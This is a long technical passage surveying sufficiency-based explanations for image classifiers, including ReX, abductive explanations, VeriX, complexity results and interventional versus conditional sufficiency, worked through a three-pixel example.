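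They also report that MultEX finds more explanations than SAG, the patch-based search by Shitole and colleagues. With the 90% requirement, this is true for ResNet50, where SAG found several sets in 30% of photographs. For ConvNeXt and ViT, SAG found several sets in 28% and 10% of photographs, about twice as often as MultEX for both. A few of SAG's sets produce a different top label, which MultEX never allows. For ConvNeXt, these are about 1% of the sets that Chockler and colleagues checked, too few to account for the gap.

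Looking for more than one set can reveal problems that a single set would not show. In one photograph that ResNet50 labels "racket", two of the sets include part of the tennis racket. A third consists of part of the player's shorts, and the network's confidence is slightly higher for it (0.25, against about 0.23 for the others). The network has apparently learned to associate tennis clothing with rackets. The racket is also visible in the full photograph, so the shorts may not have decided that photograph's label.

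Rounding errors can also matter when sets are this small. According to ReX's *Configuration* page, a set that restores the label when the network processes 64 pictures at once can fail when it processes one at a time, and requiring a minimum confidence reduces such errors.

The number of sets is also related to whether the label is correct. In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) used a different search, which replaces hidden pixels with those of the average training image. It divides the visible part of the picture into 16 regions, removes the one that affects the confidence least, and repeats until removing any region would change the label. It then sets the remaining pixels aside as one set and looks for another in the rest of the picture.

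They applied this to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set with the network ResNet-101. The network's label was correct 54% of the time when the search found only one pixel set, 81% when it found two, and 94% when it found ten or more. Among photographs labelled "pizza", those with more than five sets were typical pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings, while those with one set included pizzas without sauce and some pictures of other things. The search uses only the network's own label, so the count could help flag doubtful labels when nobody knows the right answer.

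### Differences between networks

The large sets for ViT might suggest that transformers need to see more of a picture than convolutional networks do. A larger comparison does not support this. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly and colleagues ran ReX with the same settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 15 networks, three from each of five families:

| Family | Type | Average set size, range over three networks |
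|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | convolutional | 5.0% to 8.1% |
| EVA | transformer | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| ViT | transformer | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 13.4% to 14.4% |
| Inception | convolutional | 23.0% to 25.0% |

The families with the smallest sets include one of each type. It is also uncertain whether ResNet or ViT has smaller sets. ResNet50's sets were about a fifth the size of ViT-B/32's in the 2026 evaluation, but here the sets for all three ResNet-152 networks are larger than those for two of the three ViT networks. The two studies used different versions of each family, trained in different ways, so set size seems to depend on the individual trained network at least as much as on its family.

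Kelly and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the families, and within every family except Inception. They conclude that larger networks tend to have smaller sets, but the networks also differ in their training data, and both "Huge" ViT networks have larger sets than the "Large" one.

The location of the sets also differs between networks. For photographs that the best network of each family labelled correctly, the average Dice coefficient between two networks' sets ranged from 0.14 for EVA and Inception to 0.30 for ConvNeXt and ViT. Some of this disagreement may come from the search. A picture can have several separate sets, but ReX returns only the one it ranks highest, and that ranking could differ between two networks that accept the same sets.

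Networks can also have similar sets but give different labels. EVA's and a ConvNeXt network's sets for a picture of a home theatre were similar in size and position, but EVA chose "home theater" and ConvNeXt chose "television". All the best networks labelled a grey fox "hyena". Their sets covered the middle and rear of the body but left out the black-tipped tail, one of the features people use to recognise the animal.

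For all 15 networks, the sets were larger on average when the label was wrong. After allowing for differences between networks, Kelly and colleagues estimate the increase at 2.6% of the image (standard error 0.4%). They suggest checking whether the size of a new picture's set is typical of correct or incorrect labels. The effect looks too small for this check to be reliable on single pictures. In the 2026 evaluation, the standard deviation of ReX's set sizes on ImageNet was 2.4% of the image for ConvNeXt, 3.5% for ResNet50 and 13.3% for ViT. Many correctly labelled pictures would therefore have larger sets than a typical mislabelled one.

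It is also unclear whether a small set is a good sign. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting, where a network learns details of its training pictures that do not carry over to others. They call large networks "myopic" because these networks can be highly confident from so few pixels. But they also note that nearly every picture ReX creates is unlike the training data, and that a network has to handle many such pictures before ReX can find a small set. Inception's large sets could therefore mean that it handles covered pictures badly, not that it uses more of an ordinary photograph. Set sizes measured with only one masking value cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

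## Sufficiency for every possible image

With a single background, the explanation of 111 in the three-pixel classifier could be one pixel, a pair or nothing at all, depending on the background. One way to avoid choosing a background is to require a pixel set to keep the label on all of them. Suppose a classifier N gives the image v the label c. An abductive explanation is a minimal set S of pixels that satisfies this condition:

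For every possible image x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all pixels i in S, then N(x) = c.

The other common name, prime implicant explanation, comes from logic. An implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and it is prime if every condition is needed.

Kelly and Chockler prove that the causal and abductive definitions of an explanation are equivalent when K contains every possible image. Pasting S into all possible images produces exactly the images that agree with v on S, so EX1(b) is the same as the condition above. Both definitions also require minimality. EX3 holds because K contains v, and EX1(a) follows from Theorem 1 as long as the classifier doesn't give every image the same label.

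The equivalence depends on the pixel-value encoding. A set of pixels could preserve the label in every context of the mask encoding but not when pasted into a different picture.

For the three-pixel classifier, the abductive explanations are therefore the same as the sufficient causes: the whole image at 111, and either A alone or B with C at 001. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) describes a general way to derive such sets from contrastive examples, which are sets of pixels whose change can alter the label. When pixels are independent, the minimal contrastive examples are the actual causes of the label. A set is an abductive explanation exactly when it contains at least one pixel from every contrastive example and no strict subset does. At 001 the actual causes are {A, B} and {A, C}, so the explanations are {A} and {B, C}. At 111 each pixel is an actual cause by itself, so the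 only explanation is {A, B, C}.

### Why these sets contain the single-background ones

If a pixel set V keeps the label on every image in K, and K includes the fully covered picture, then V restores the label on that picture, so it satisfies EXIM1. If some strict subset of V also satisfies EXIM1, we can replace V with that subset and repeat until no strict subset does. The result is a single-context explanation contained in the original V.

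Kelly and Chockler's Lemma 4.2 states the inclusion the other way round, with the multi-context explanation inside a single-context one. The three-pixel classifier refutes this. At 111 with a black mask, the only single-context explanation is A, which cannot contain the multi-context explanation of all three pixels. In their proof, they argue that minimality is stricter with more contexts, so the set must be smaller. But extra contexts make it harder for a set to be sufficient, so a subset that was enough for one background may not be enough for all of them.

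An abductive explanation must therefore contain a single-background explanation for each background. For 111, the background 011 requires A, 101 requires B and 110 requires C.

Kelly and Chockler also write that causal explanations have all the formal properties of logic-based ones and are efficiently computable for any image classifier. But these two advantages apply to different pixel sets. The equivalence with logic-based explanations requires a set to be sufficient for every image in K, while their algorithm tests two partly covered pictures at each step. The sets it finds are not guaranteed to be sufficient with other backgrounds.

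### Arguments for and against

Abductive explanations are attractive because their guarantee has no exceptions. Bassan and colleagues recommend this strict kind of sufficiency for safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample may be crucial. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a network that diagnoses skin disease. An explanation that attributes the diagnosis only to the patient's lesions is wrong, and may hide a bias, if patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses. An abductive explanation would have to include pixels that show the skin tone.

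Wu and colleagues also tested how often explanations fail when they aren't guaranteed to be sufficient. They used Anchors, a tool that selects segments of an image that are almost sufficient for the label. They pasted each of 100 Anchors explanations for handwritten digits and 100 for traffic signs onto 1,000 other images from the same collection. Only 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the traffic sign explanations kept the label on all 1,000 images.

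The main objection is that the guarantee covers images nobody will ever see. There are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, and nearly all of them look like noise. Any of them can force more pixels into the explanation. Bassan and Katz point out that attackers have found single pixels that can change the label even in large networks, and that every abductive explanation has to include such pixels. Wu and colleagues consider it unnecessary and unrealistic to allow every possible input. Bassan and colleagues add that a network's response to images unlike its training data may be misleading about which pixels are sufficient.

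*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) gives some idea of how small the sets can be without the guarantee. It trains a small network to select pixels, and penalises the network if the classifier changes its label when random noise fills the rest of the picture. For handwritten digits, the selected sets contain only 1% to 2% of the pixels, while the abductive explanations that the paper shows for comparison cover large parts of each digit. However, success on samples of noise does not rule out a background that would change the label.

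A large abductive explanation can still be accurate, because for each pixel in it, the classifier would give a different label to some image that keeps all the explanation's other pixels. But that image may look nothing like a photograph, so the explanation is less useful to someone who wants to know which part of an ordinary photograph mattered.

### Testing images within a fixed distance

A compromise is to let K contain only images close to the original. Wu and colleagues choose a number ε and allow each pixel outside the set to change by at most ε. A set is sufficient if no combination of such changes alters the label. Bassan and colleagues call this robust sufficiency.

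The choice of ε can determine the whole explanation. In the three-pixel classifier, an ε below 1 allows no changes, because pixels can only be 0 or 1. K then contains only the original image, and the explanation is the empty set. With ε = 1, K contains all eight images, and the explanation of 111 is the whole image. Wu and colleagues show a more gradual effect with a handwritten 0. When ε is 100% of the brightness range, pixels outside the explanation can take any value. As ε falls, more pixels can be left out of the explanation, and at 1% none are needed. They suggest colouring each pixel by the largest ε at which it can be left out, so that users can see the effect of ε before choosing a value.

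Even with a small ε, there are far too many images to test one by one. VeriX, the tool that Wu and colleagues built, uses a verifier instead. This is a program that takes a network and a range of values for each pixel. It either proves that no image in that range changes the label or returns an image that does. VeriX starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them in order:

1. Allow the next pixel to vary, along with all the pixels already set free.
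2. Ask the verifier whether the label can change.
3. If it cannot, leave this pixel free. If it can, fix the pixel again and make it part of the explanation.

We can apply this to the image 001 in the three-pixel classifier, with all eight images in K. If we free A first, the label cannot change, so A stays free. Freeing B as well allows 111, which has output 1, so B has to be fixed. Freeing C instead allows 100, which also has output 1, so C has to be fixed too, and the explanation is B and C. If we go through the pixels in the order B, C, A, we can free B and C, and the explanation is A alone. Both sets are minimal, but the first is twice as large.

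Deleting pixels one at a time in a single pass gives a minimal set here, although it could fail with a single background. Pasting original pixels into an image from K produces another image in K, whether K contains every image or only those within ε. Adding pixels to a sufficient set therefore cannot make it insufficient, so testing pixels one at a time is enough, as it is for a monotonic classifier.

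To get smaller sets, VeriX first measures how much the network's confidence falls when each pixel is changed alone, and then frees the least sensitive pixels first. Wu and colleagues compared this with a random order, and also tried a faster verifier that sometimes fails to reach an answer:

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 5% | 0.5% |
| Average size, least sensitive pixels first | 181 pixels | 357 pixels |
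| Average size, random order | 294 pixels | 384 pixels |
| Average size, faster verifier | 331 pixels | 385 pixels |
| Average time, full verifier | 175 seconds | 854 seconds |
| Average time, faster verifier | 106 seconds | 858 seconds |

(Both the times and the sizes for the faster verifier are for the order that starts with the least sensitive pixels.)

A digit image has 784 pixels, so the smallest of these averages is about 23% of the image, even though the other pixels can change by only 5%. If the faster verifier reaches no answer, VeriX keeps the pixel, so the resulting set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

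Wu and colleagues report that all of VeriX's explanations are robust, compared with 37% and 15% of those from Anchors. The comparison favours VeriX because its guarantee covers only changes of up to 5% or 0.5% per pixel, whereas the Anchors test replaced everything outside the explanation with another image, a test that VeriX's sets might also fail.

The sets that VeriX finds include dark pixels, which an explanation with a black mask can never include. The explanation for a handwritten 2 contains parts of both the white stroke and the black background. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network needs the dark pixels on the left and in the middle to rule out a 0 or a 3. They found something similar in a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera on its wing. The explanations include stretches of tarmac with no line, apparently because the network checks that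 the centreline is absent there.

### Verification without a distance limit

Kelly and Chockler argue that abductive explanations do not suit image classifiers because computing them efficiently requires a monotonic or linear model. Bassan and Katz computed them for networks that were neither monotonic nor linear, letting the free pixels take any value, but the networks were very small, each with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 and 10 units. One classified handwritten digits and the other pictures of clothing.

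Their method runs two searches at once. One frees pixels in order, as VeriX does, and its current set gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest explanation. The other finds a lower limit by looking for single pixels and pairs of pixels that can change the label. Every explanation must contain each of those single pixels and at least one pixel from each pair. If the current set has 7 pixels and the lower limit is 5, the set is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest explanation.

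Bassan and Katz tested each network on the 100 images it classified with the least confidence, and allowed one hour per image. At the end, the upper limit was on average 1.61 times the lower limit for digits and 1.19 times for clothing. Images classified with low confidence tend to have larger explanations, so these tests are harder than average.

They also grouped neighbouring pixels into bundles and fixed or freed each bundle as a whole. Every search then finished within the hour. The 84% improvement in timeouts on digits seems to mean that about 84% of the searches over single pixels had run out of time. The bundles were easier to recognise as parts of a picture but contained many more pixels than necessary.

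*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduces *VeriX+*, which finds smaller sets than VeriX in less time. *FAME* (2026) reports smaller sets and shorter times than VeriX+. Its method calculates limits on the network's possible outputs instead of searching for an exact answer, and it can set many pixels free at once. This made it possible to find sufficient sets for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where exact methods are too slow. The sets may be larger than minimal ones, but *FAME* includes a way to limit how much larger. ReX handles far larger photographs in about six seconds, but without a formal guarantee.

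### How the reference affects the difficulty

All these tools look for minimal sets. Finding a smallest set, which is already NP-complete for a single baseline, becomes harder with other references. Bassan and colleagues give these results for networks with ReLU units:

| Reference | What it takes to check one set | Finding a smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline image | one run of the network | NP-complete |
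| Every image within a given distance | a proof that there are no exceptions | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Images drawn from a distribution | the probability that the label stays the same | NP^PP-hard |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of deciding whether some choice works in every possible case, here whether some pixel set works for every image. For problems in NP^PP, checking the choice involves a probability instead. Researchers generally believe that both classes contain problems much harder than any in NP.

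Even approximating the smallest sufficient set is hard in the worst case. With n pixels and the distance-limited reference, finding a sufficient set within a factor of n^(1/2−t) of the smallest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for any t above 0. Bassan and colleagues propose training networks to output a sufficient set along with each label, which avoids a separate search.

Kelly and Chockler state that checking whether a given set V is minimal and sufficient is co-NP-complete for any set of contexts K, just as it is for one background, and they call this "somewhat surprising". To show that V is not an explanation, their proof uses either a context where V fails or a smaller set that works in all of K. One run of the classifier confirms that V fails in a given context, but confirming that a smaller set works takes a run for every context in K. This is quick if K is a short list, but impossible in practice if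 K contains every possible image.

For abductive explanations, the claim would imply that NP and co-NP are equal, which most researchers doubt. To see this, take any logical formula φ and treat its variables as pixels. Add two more pixels, P and Q, and let the classifier output 1 exactly when P is 1 and either Q is 1 or φ is false. The image to explain has P = 1 and Q = 1, so the classifier outputs 1.

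P and Q together guarantee the output 1, and P is always needed. Q is needed only if some values of the other pixels make φ true, because otherwise P alone guarantees the output. So P and Q are an abductive explanation exactly when φ can be true. Deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, so checking abductive explanations is NP-hard and could be in co-NP only if every NP problem were.

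The correct class is DP, which also covers checking an actual cause in a general causal model. Checking that V is sufficient is a co-NP problem, and checking that it is minimal is an NP problem because the evidence is one counterexample for each pixel in V. To show that the whole problem is as hard as any in DP, we can add a second formula that uses separate pixels and is false in the original image, and make the classifier output 0 whenever this formula is true. P and Q are then an explanation exactly when φ can be true and the second formula cannot.

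This argument works only if we can test minimality by removing one pixel at a time. If K is too large to list and pasting original pixels into an image in K can produce one outside K, we may have to consider every smaller set. The same reasoning then shows only that the problem is in Π₂ᵖ, the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ with "yes" and "no" answers exchanged.

### From pixels to latent features

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) keep the guarantee but replace pixels with larger units, arguing that single pixels are the wrong level of detail for a human reader. They study networks that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are typical parts of training images. The network first turns the picture into a grid of latent features, each a list of numbers summarising one region. It then scores how strongly each prototype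 appears anywhere in the grid and adds up these scores, using different weights for each class.

Such networks usually explain a label by showing the prototypes with the highest scores. Soria and colleagues show with an invented example that this can mislead. A network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in picture 1 | Score in picture 2 |
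|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Picture 1 gets a total of 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network chooses royal. The usual explanation would be the royal's beak, which has the highest score, 8. The royal's beak also has the highest score in picture 2, but the totals there are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network chooses emperor.

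An abductive latent explanation has to rule out cases like picture 2. Suppose we also state that the neck patch has the second-highest score, 3. The three remaining scores must then be between 0 and 3. The worst case for royal is 3 for the emperor's beak, 3 for the black back and white belly, and 0 for the crests. The totals are then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the two stated scores guarantee the royal label. The neck patch is an emperor feature, but its score helps because it shows that the emperor's features are weak.

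This guarantee covers every image whose latent features fit the stated scores, whatever its pixels are. Checking it doesn't require pasting pixels into other images or running a verifier, because limits on the scores are enough to compare the totals. These limits may also allow combinations of scores that no real image produces, so an explanation can be larger than necessary.

In practice, the explanations are large. Guaranteeing the label took more than ten prototypes on average for every collection except handwritten digits. The average was 41 for CIFAR-10 and 239 for a collection of 200 bird species. For the birds, it was 217 when the network was right and 352 when it was wrong. A second method, which states how close each region is to particular prototypes, needed thousands of such facts for some collections. Soria and colleagues acknowledge that people can't easily read explanations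 of this size, and conclude that these networks are less interpretable than their designers claim.

The network's design makes a considerable difference. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several other kinds of prototype network. PIP-Net, in which most of the weights between prototypes and classes are zero, needed an average of 18 prototypes for birds, 30 for pets and 103 for flowers, using whichever method gave the smallest sets. For two of the other networks, the distance-based methods ran out of time on the birds.

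### Keeping and erasing concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, build explanations from named concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest". They locate each concept as a direction in the network's internal representation of a picture and remove that direction to erase the concept. An explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, when kept, preserves the label no matter which other concepts are erased. For some pictures, "harbour" was enough for the label "ship", and "forest" was enough for "deer". Both concepts describe the surroundings, so such results can show that a network relies on the background.

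"Every possible" has a much narrower meaning here. With n concepts, K contains only the 2ⁿ ways to keep or erase them in the representation of one picture, so it resembles the set of all partial coverings in the mask encoding.

Their vocabularies contain 150 to 300 concepts, so even this K is too large to check in full. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the last part of the network is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never removes the original label. A set of concepts is then sufficient if the network keeps the label when all other concepts are erased, which takes one run to check. They report experiments that support the assumption, but they do not prove it. If it fails for an image, the check shows only that the set is enough when all the other concepts are erased. The corresponding assumption for pixels failed for the ladybug photograph.

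Erasing a concept is also less exact than covering a pixel, because it can change the strength of other concepts. One of the three erasure methods could change the representation even when no concept was erased. This often changed the label in VGG-type networks, so Canizales and colleagues did not use that method on them.

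## Sufficiency relative to the training distribution

For the three-pixel classifier, the abductive explanation of 111 contains all three pixels only because of the images 011, 101 and 110. If the classifier never receives any of these images, including all three pixels adds no protection. The same problem arises on a larger scale with photographs, since almost every possible image is noise.

One remedy is to weight each context by the probability of its image. Noise images then get almost no weight, and a pixel set only has to be sufficient on the kind of image the classifier will be used on. Chockler and Halpern write that the network "presumably learns" these probabilities during training, but this is doubtful because an ordinary classifier is trained to predict an image's label, and none of its outputs gives the probability of the image. The probabilities have to come from another source,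 such as the training images or a separate model fitted to them.

### Pasting pixels in, or selecting images that contain them

Suppose the pixels S have the values s in the image we want to explain, and the label is c. "S is enough for the training images" can mean two things:

- Interventional sufficiency is Pr([S ← s](O = c)), the probability that β limits in Halpern's definition. We paste the chosen pixels into every image we draw.
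- Conditional sufficiency is Pr(O = c | S = s). We draw images, keep only those that already contain the chosen pixels, and record how often they have the label.

Bassan and colleagues use the second formula to define a probabilistic sufficient reason, and require the probability to be at least 1 − δ. They describe the condition as "fixing" the chosen pixels, which is easy to misread as pasting them.

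The two probabilities are equal if the pixels in S are statistically independent of the others, because the images that contain S then have the same mix of backgrounds as the rest. Statistical independence differs from causal independence, which pixels can have even when they are strongly correlated.

The two differ, for example, when the three-pixel classifier's training images are 000, 100 and 111, all equally likely. Their outputs are 0, 1 and 1.

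| Pixels set to 1 | 000, 100 and 111 after pasting | Interventional sufficiency | Training images that already contain the pixels | Conditional sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 000, 100, 111 | 2/3 | all three | 2/3 |
| A | 100, 100, 111 | 1 | 100, 111 | 1 |
| B | 010, 110, 111 | 1/3 | 111 | 1 |
| C | 001, 101, 111 | 1/3 | 111 | 1 |
| A and B | 110, 110, 111 | 1/3 | 111 | 1 |
| A and C | 101, 101, 111 | 1/3 | 111 | 1 |
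| B and C | 011, 111, 111 | 2/3 | 111 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 111, 111, 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

A is sufficient under either interpretation. Pasting A into 000 gives 100, which is a training image. Pasting B produces 010 and 110, hybrids that were not in the training data. The classifier outputs 0 for both, so pasting B makes an output of 1 less likely than pasting nothing does.

B is enough under conditioning because 111 is the only training image in which B is white. The only training image with output 0 is 000, so any one white pixel rules it out. This result doesn't depend on how the classifier uses B. Suppose we replace the classifier with a simpler one that copies A and ignores B and C. It gives the same outputs for all three training images, so every figure in the last column stays the same, and B still counts as enough even though the new classifier ignores it. The interventional figure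 for B does change, from 1/3 to 2/3, which is the figure for no pixels at all.

If we require certainty, any set that passes the pasting test also passes the conditioning test, because pasting pixels into an image that already contains them changes nothing. If we require less than certainty, either probability can be larger. For example, if 90% of images are 000, 9% are 101 and 1% are 111, pasting A gives the output 1 in 91% of cases, but only 10% of the images in which A is already white have that output.

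Here are the minimal sets that are certain to give the output 1, for each reference used so far:

| Reference | Minimal sufficient sets for 111 |
|---|---|
| Black mask | A |
| White mask | the empty set |
| All eight images | A, B and C together |
| Training images, by pasting | A |
| Training images, by conditioning | A alone, B alone, C alone |

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, make the choice of reference explicit. The user supplies a distribution built from the input and some reference images, which might be all the other samples or only versions of the input with one or two features changed. They then define the sufficiency of a property as the probability of the outcome among samples that have the property. This formula has the same form as the conditional reading, but it can also give interventional sufficiency, because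 a sample can include a record of how we made it and the property can be "we pasted B into this image".

Watson and colleagues also show that Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, depend on the same choice. A feature's Shapley value is the average increase in sufficiency when it is added to a random set of other features, but the usual formula doesn't specify where the values of the remaining features come from. Two programs can therefore compute different Shapley values for the same prediction.

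### Allowing some exceptions

Requiring certainty on every likely image may still be too strict, since small adversarial changes can force a set to include many extra pixels. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) therefore allows exceptions. It defines a set as δ-relevant if the label stays the same with probability at least δ when we keep the set and randomise the other pixels.

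Their example is a classifier that reads eight bits and outputs 1 if three consecutive bits are 0. The input is 01000010, which has four zeros in a row. To guarantee the output, we must keep three consecutive zeros. If we keep only the middle two, the output is still 1 when at least one of the bits next to them is 0, which happens three times in four. Two bits are therefore enough for δ = 0.75, and neither is enough alone.

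Wäldchen and colleagues give every combination of bits the same probability. The bits are then independent, so pasting and conditioning give the same result. But this distribution is very unlike a training distribution. In a photograph, it would replace the hidden pixels with random noise. A threshold below 1 therefore permits some exceptions without making the test images more realistic.

The threshold doesn't make the smallest set easy to find, either. Wäldchen and colleagues separate the difficulty of computing the probability for one set from that of searching through the possible sets. Computing the exact probability is hard, but random samples give a good estimate unless the true value lies very close to δ. If we ignore those cases, estimating the probability becomes easy. The search stays hard, and the limit on approximating the smallest set is essentially the same as for a single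 baseline. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) treats the same search as a trade-off between the size of a set and its distortion, which for a yes-or-no classifier is half the probability that the output changes.

Minimality also becomes harder to check. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) distinguishes between sets from which we cannot drop any single feature and sets with no smaller sufficient subset. The two are the same for abductive explanations, but they can differ with a probability threshold. In the three-pixel classifier, suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the pixels are independent, with A white with probability 0.9 and B and C each white with probability 0.1. If we fix B and C as white, the output is 1 with probability 0.9. If we then drop either one, it rarely matches the other, and the probability falls to 0.09. Deleting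 one pixel at a time therefore stops at B and C, although the empty set reaches 0.738.

### Filling the hidden pixels from a learned model

Counting matching images works for three pixels but fails for photographs. Twenty greyscale pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10^48 combinations of values, so outside plain areas such as a white border, no two training photographs are likely to share the same combination. If the picture we are explaining is in the training set, it will usually be the only match. Almost any twenty of its pixels would then have a conditional sufficiency of 1, so we could not use the measure to identify which pixels explain the classifier's decision.

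The usual proposal is to fit a generative model to the training images. The model estimates how likely different images are and can fill in hidden pixels with values that suit the visible ones. To estimate conditional sufficiency, we keep the chosen pixels, have the model fill in the rest many times, and count how often the classifier returns the original label.

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, use a probabilistic circuit, a generative model that can calculate exactly some probabilities that are intractable in most other models. Conditional sufficiency, which they call the same-decision probability, is still too hard to calculate exactly, so they instead maximise the expected prediction, the classifier's score averaged over all the ways to complete the picture. For decision forests, a circuit can compute this average exactly and quickly.

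A high average score guarantees a certain level of conditional sufficiency. Suppose the classifier returns the label when its score is at least T, and no completion scores above U. Let p be the probability that the label stays the same. Completions that keep the label score at most U, and the others score below T, so the average is at most pU + (1 − p)T. Rearranging gives

p ≥ (average − T) / (U − T).

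With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an average of 0.9, the label stays the same with probability at least 0.8.

Wang and colleagues limit the number of pixels, look for the sets with the highest average score, and break ties by choosing the set whose pixel values are most probable. The tie-break favours smaller sets, because removing a pixel never makes the remaining values less probable. It also happens to pick the right pixel, A, in the three-pixel example. A, B and C all have an average score of 1, but A is white in two of the three training images, while B and C are each white in only one. If the training images were 000 and 111, all three pixels would still tie.

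They tested the method on black-and-white images of handwritten 3s and 5s, with a decision forest as the classifier, and compared it with Anchors. These are the averages over 50 images:

| Method | Conditional sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Anchors, aiming for 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Wang and colleagues, same number of pixels as Anchors | 0.86 |
| Wang and colleagues, up to 10 pixels | 0.99 |
| Wang and colleagues, up to 20 pixels | 1.00 |

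Ten pixels are about 1.3% of each image. Most of the chosen pixels are in the upper half, where a 3 and a 5 differ, and some are black pixels where the other digit would have a stroke.

The comparison favours Wang and colleagues, because they drew the test images from the same circuit that guided their search. Anchors tests its explanations on altered versions of the input, so its target of 0.95 applies to a different distribution. The two methods were nearly equal on census data with 11 features, where Anchors reached 0.98 with about two features and Wang and colleagues reached 0.97. Explanations that had to hold for every possible input needed 4.3 features on average.

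It isn't clear how far this extends to photographs. The fast calculation works for certain classifiers, including decision forests and logistic regression, but not for neural networks in general. Sampling works with any classifier, but it requires a model that can complete a colour photograph convincingly.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

We can exclude inputs that never occur instead of estimating probabilities. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give a medical example. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "the patient took A and did not take B" is longer than necessary, because taking A already implies not taking B. They leave the classifier's output undefined for impossible inputs and look for minimal sets that guarantee the label on all the others, which is conditional sufficiency with a required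 probability of 1.

One of their examples resembles the three-pixel classifier. The output is 1 when two features match, and in the input being explained both are 1. Without constraints, the explanation must include both features. Under the constraint that the second feature is 1 whenever the first is, the first alone is enough.

Gorji and Rubin prove that every explanation found without constraints contains one that takes them into account, so constraints can shorten the shortest explanation but never lengthen it. They also show that existing search methods can find the constrained explanations, which are the ordinary abductive explanations of a new function that outputs 1 if the input is impossible or the classifier outputs 1. Outputting 0 for impossible inputs instead gives the longest explanations, because each one must then also guarantee that the input is possible.

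Someone has to supply the constraints. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract them automatically from training data as if-then rules, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". On the same kind of census data, though with more features, the rules roughly halved the smallest explanations:

| Classifier | Average smallest size, any input possible | Average smallest size, with rules |
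|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 |
| Binarized neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 |

The rules also changed which explanations counted as correct. Across all the datasets, 7% of the Anchors explanations for binarized neural networks guaranteed the label on every possible input, but 70% guaranteed it on the inputs that the rules allowed. For SHAP, the share rose from 59% to 95%. Much of the apparent unreliability of these tools therefore came from inputs that break the patterns in the data.

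Constraints can increase the number of features that must change to flip a label. Yu and colleagues give the example of a separated person whose relationship is "not in family". Changing the person's status to married flips the prediction to a high income, but the rules don't allow a married person to have that relationship, so both features must change. Halpern's causal clause has no such limit, because a test for an actual cause may use images outside K.

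Both papers test their methods on tables, and Gorji and Rubin also use tic-tac-toe boards. In a table, one column often determines another exactly. Pixels in a photograph are related more loosely, so strict rules about them may be rare outside special cases such as a border that is always black.

### Credit through correlation

The main objection to conditional sufficiency is that it attributes the effect of some pixels to others. Yu and colleagues give a starker example than B in the three-pixel classifier. A classifier outputs 1 when at least two of the features a, b and c are 1. The input has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. If a and b are always 1 when c is 0, then c = 0 is a minimal sufficient explanation of the output 1, even though c = 0 counts against that output and a and b produced it.

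In Gorji and Rubin's tic-tac-toe example, one valid explanation of X's win looks strange because it doesn't mention any X. Player X has won with the top row. Once the constraints include the rule that players take turns, one of the 46 explanations is that the bottom right corner holds an O and the three squares around it are empty. If the game is over, this implies that X won. At most six squares are full, so O has at most three pieces. One of them is in that corner, and every line through the corner uses an empty square, so O has no line. The board isn't full, so the game isn't a draw.

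One reply is that such explanations are true and can be useful. Someone who knows that a picture comes from the training distribution and sees that B is white can correctly infer the output. Gorji and Rubin want explanations to support this kind of inference. They require that two classifiers with the same outputs on all possible inputs have the same explanations. But the three-pixel classifier and the one that copies A agree on every training image, so no definition that meets this requirement can show that only one of them reads B.

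Adding Halpern's causal clause helps in some cases. At a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, changing either a or b alone changes the output, but c is not part of any actual cause, so the clause rejects c = 0. It also rejects B for the classifier that copies A. It accepts B for the original three-pixel classifier, where B = 1 is an actual cause. This is reasonable because that classifier does use B, but the check relies on the image 101, which never occurs.

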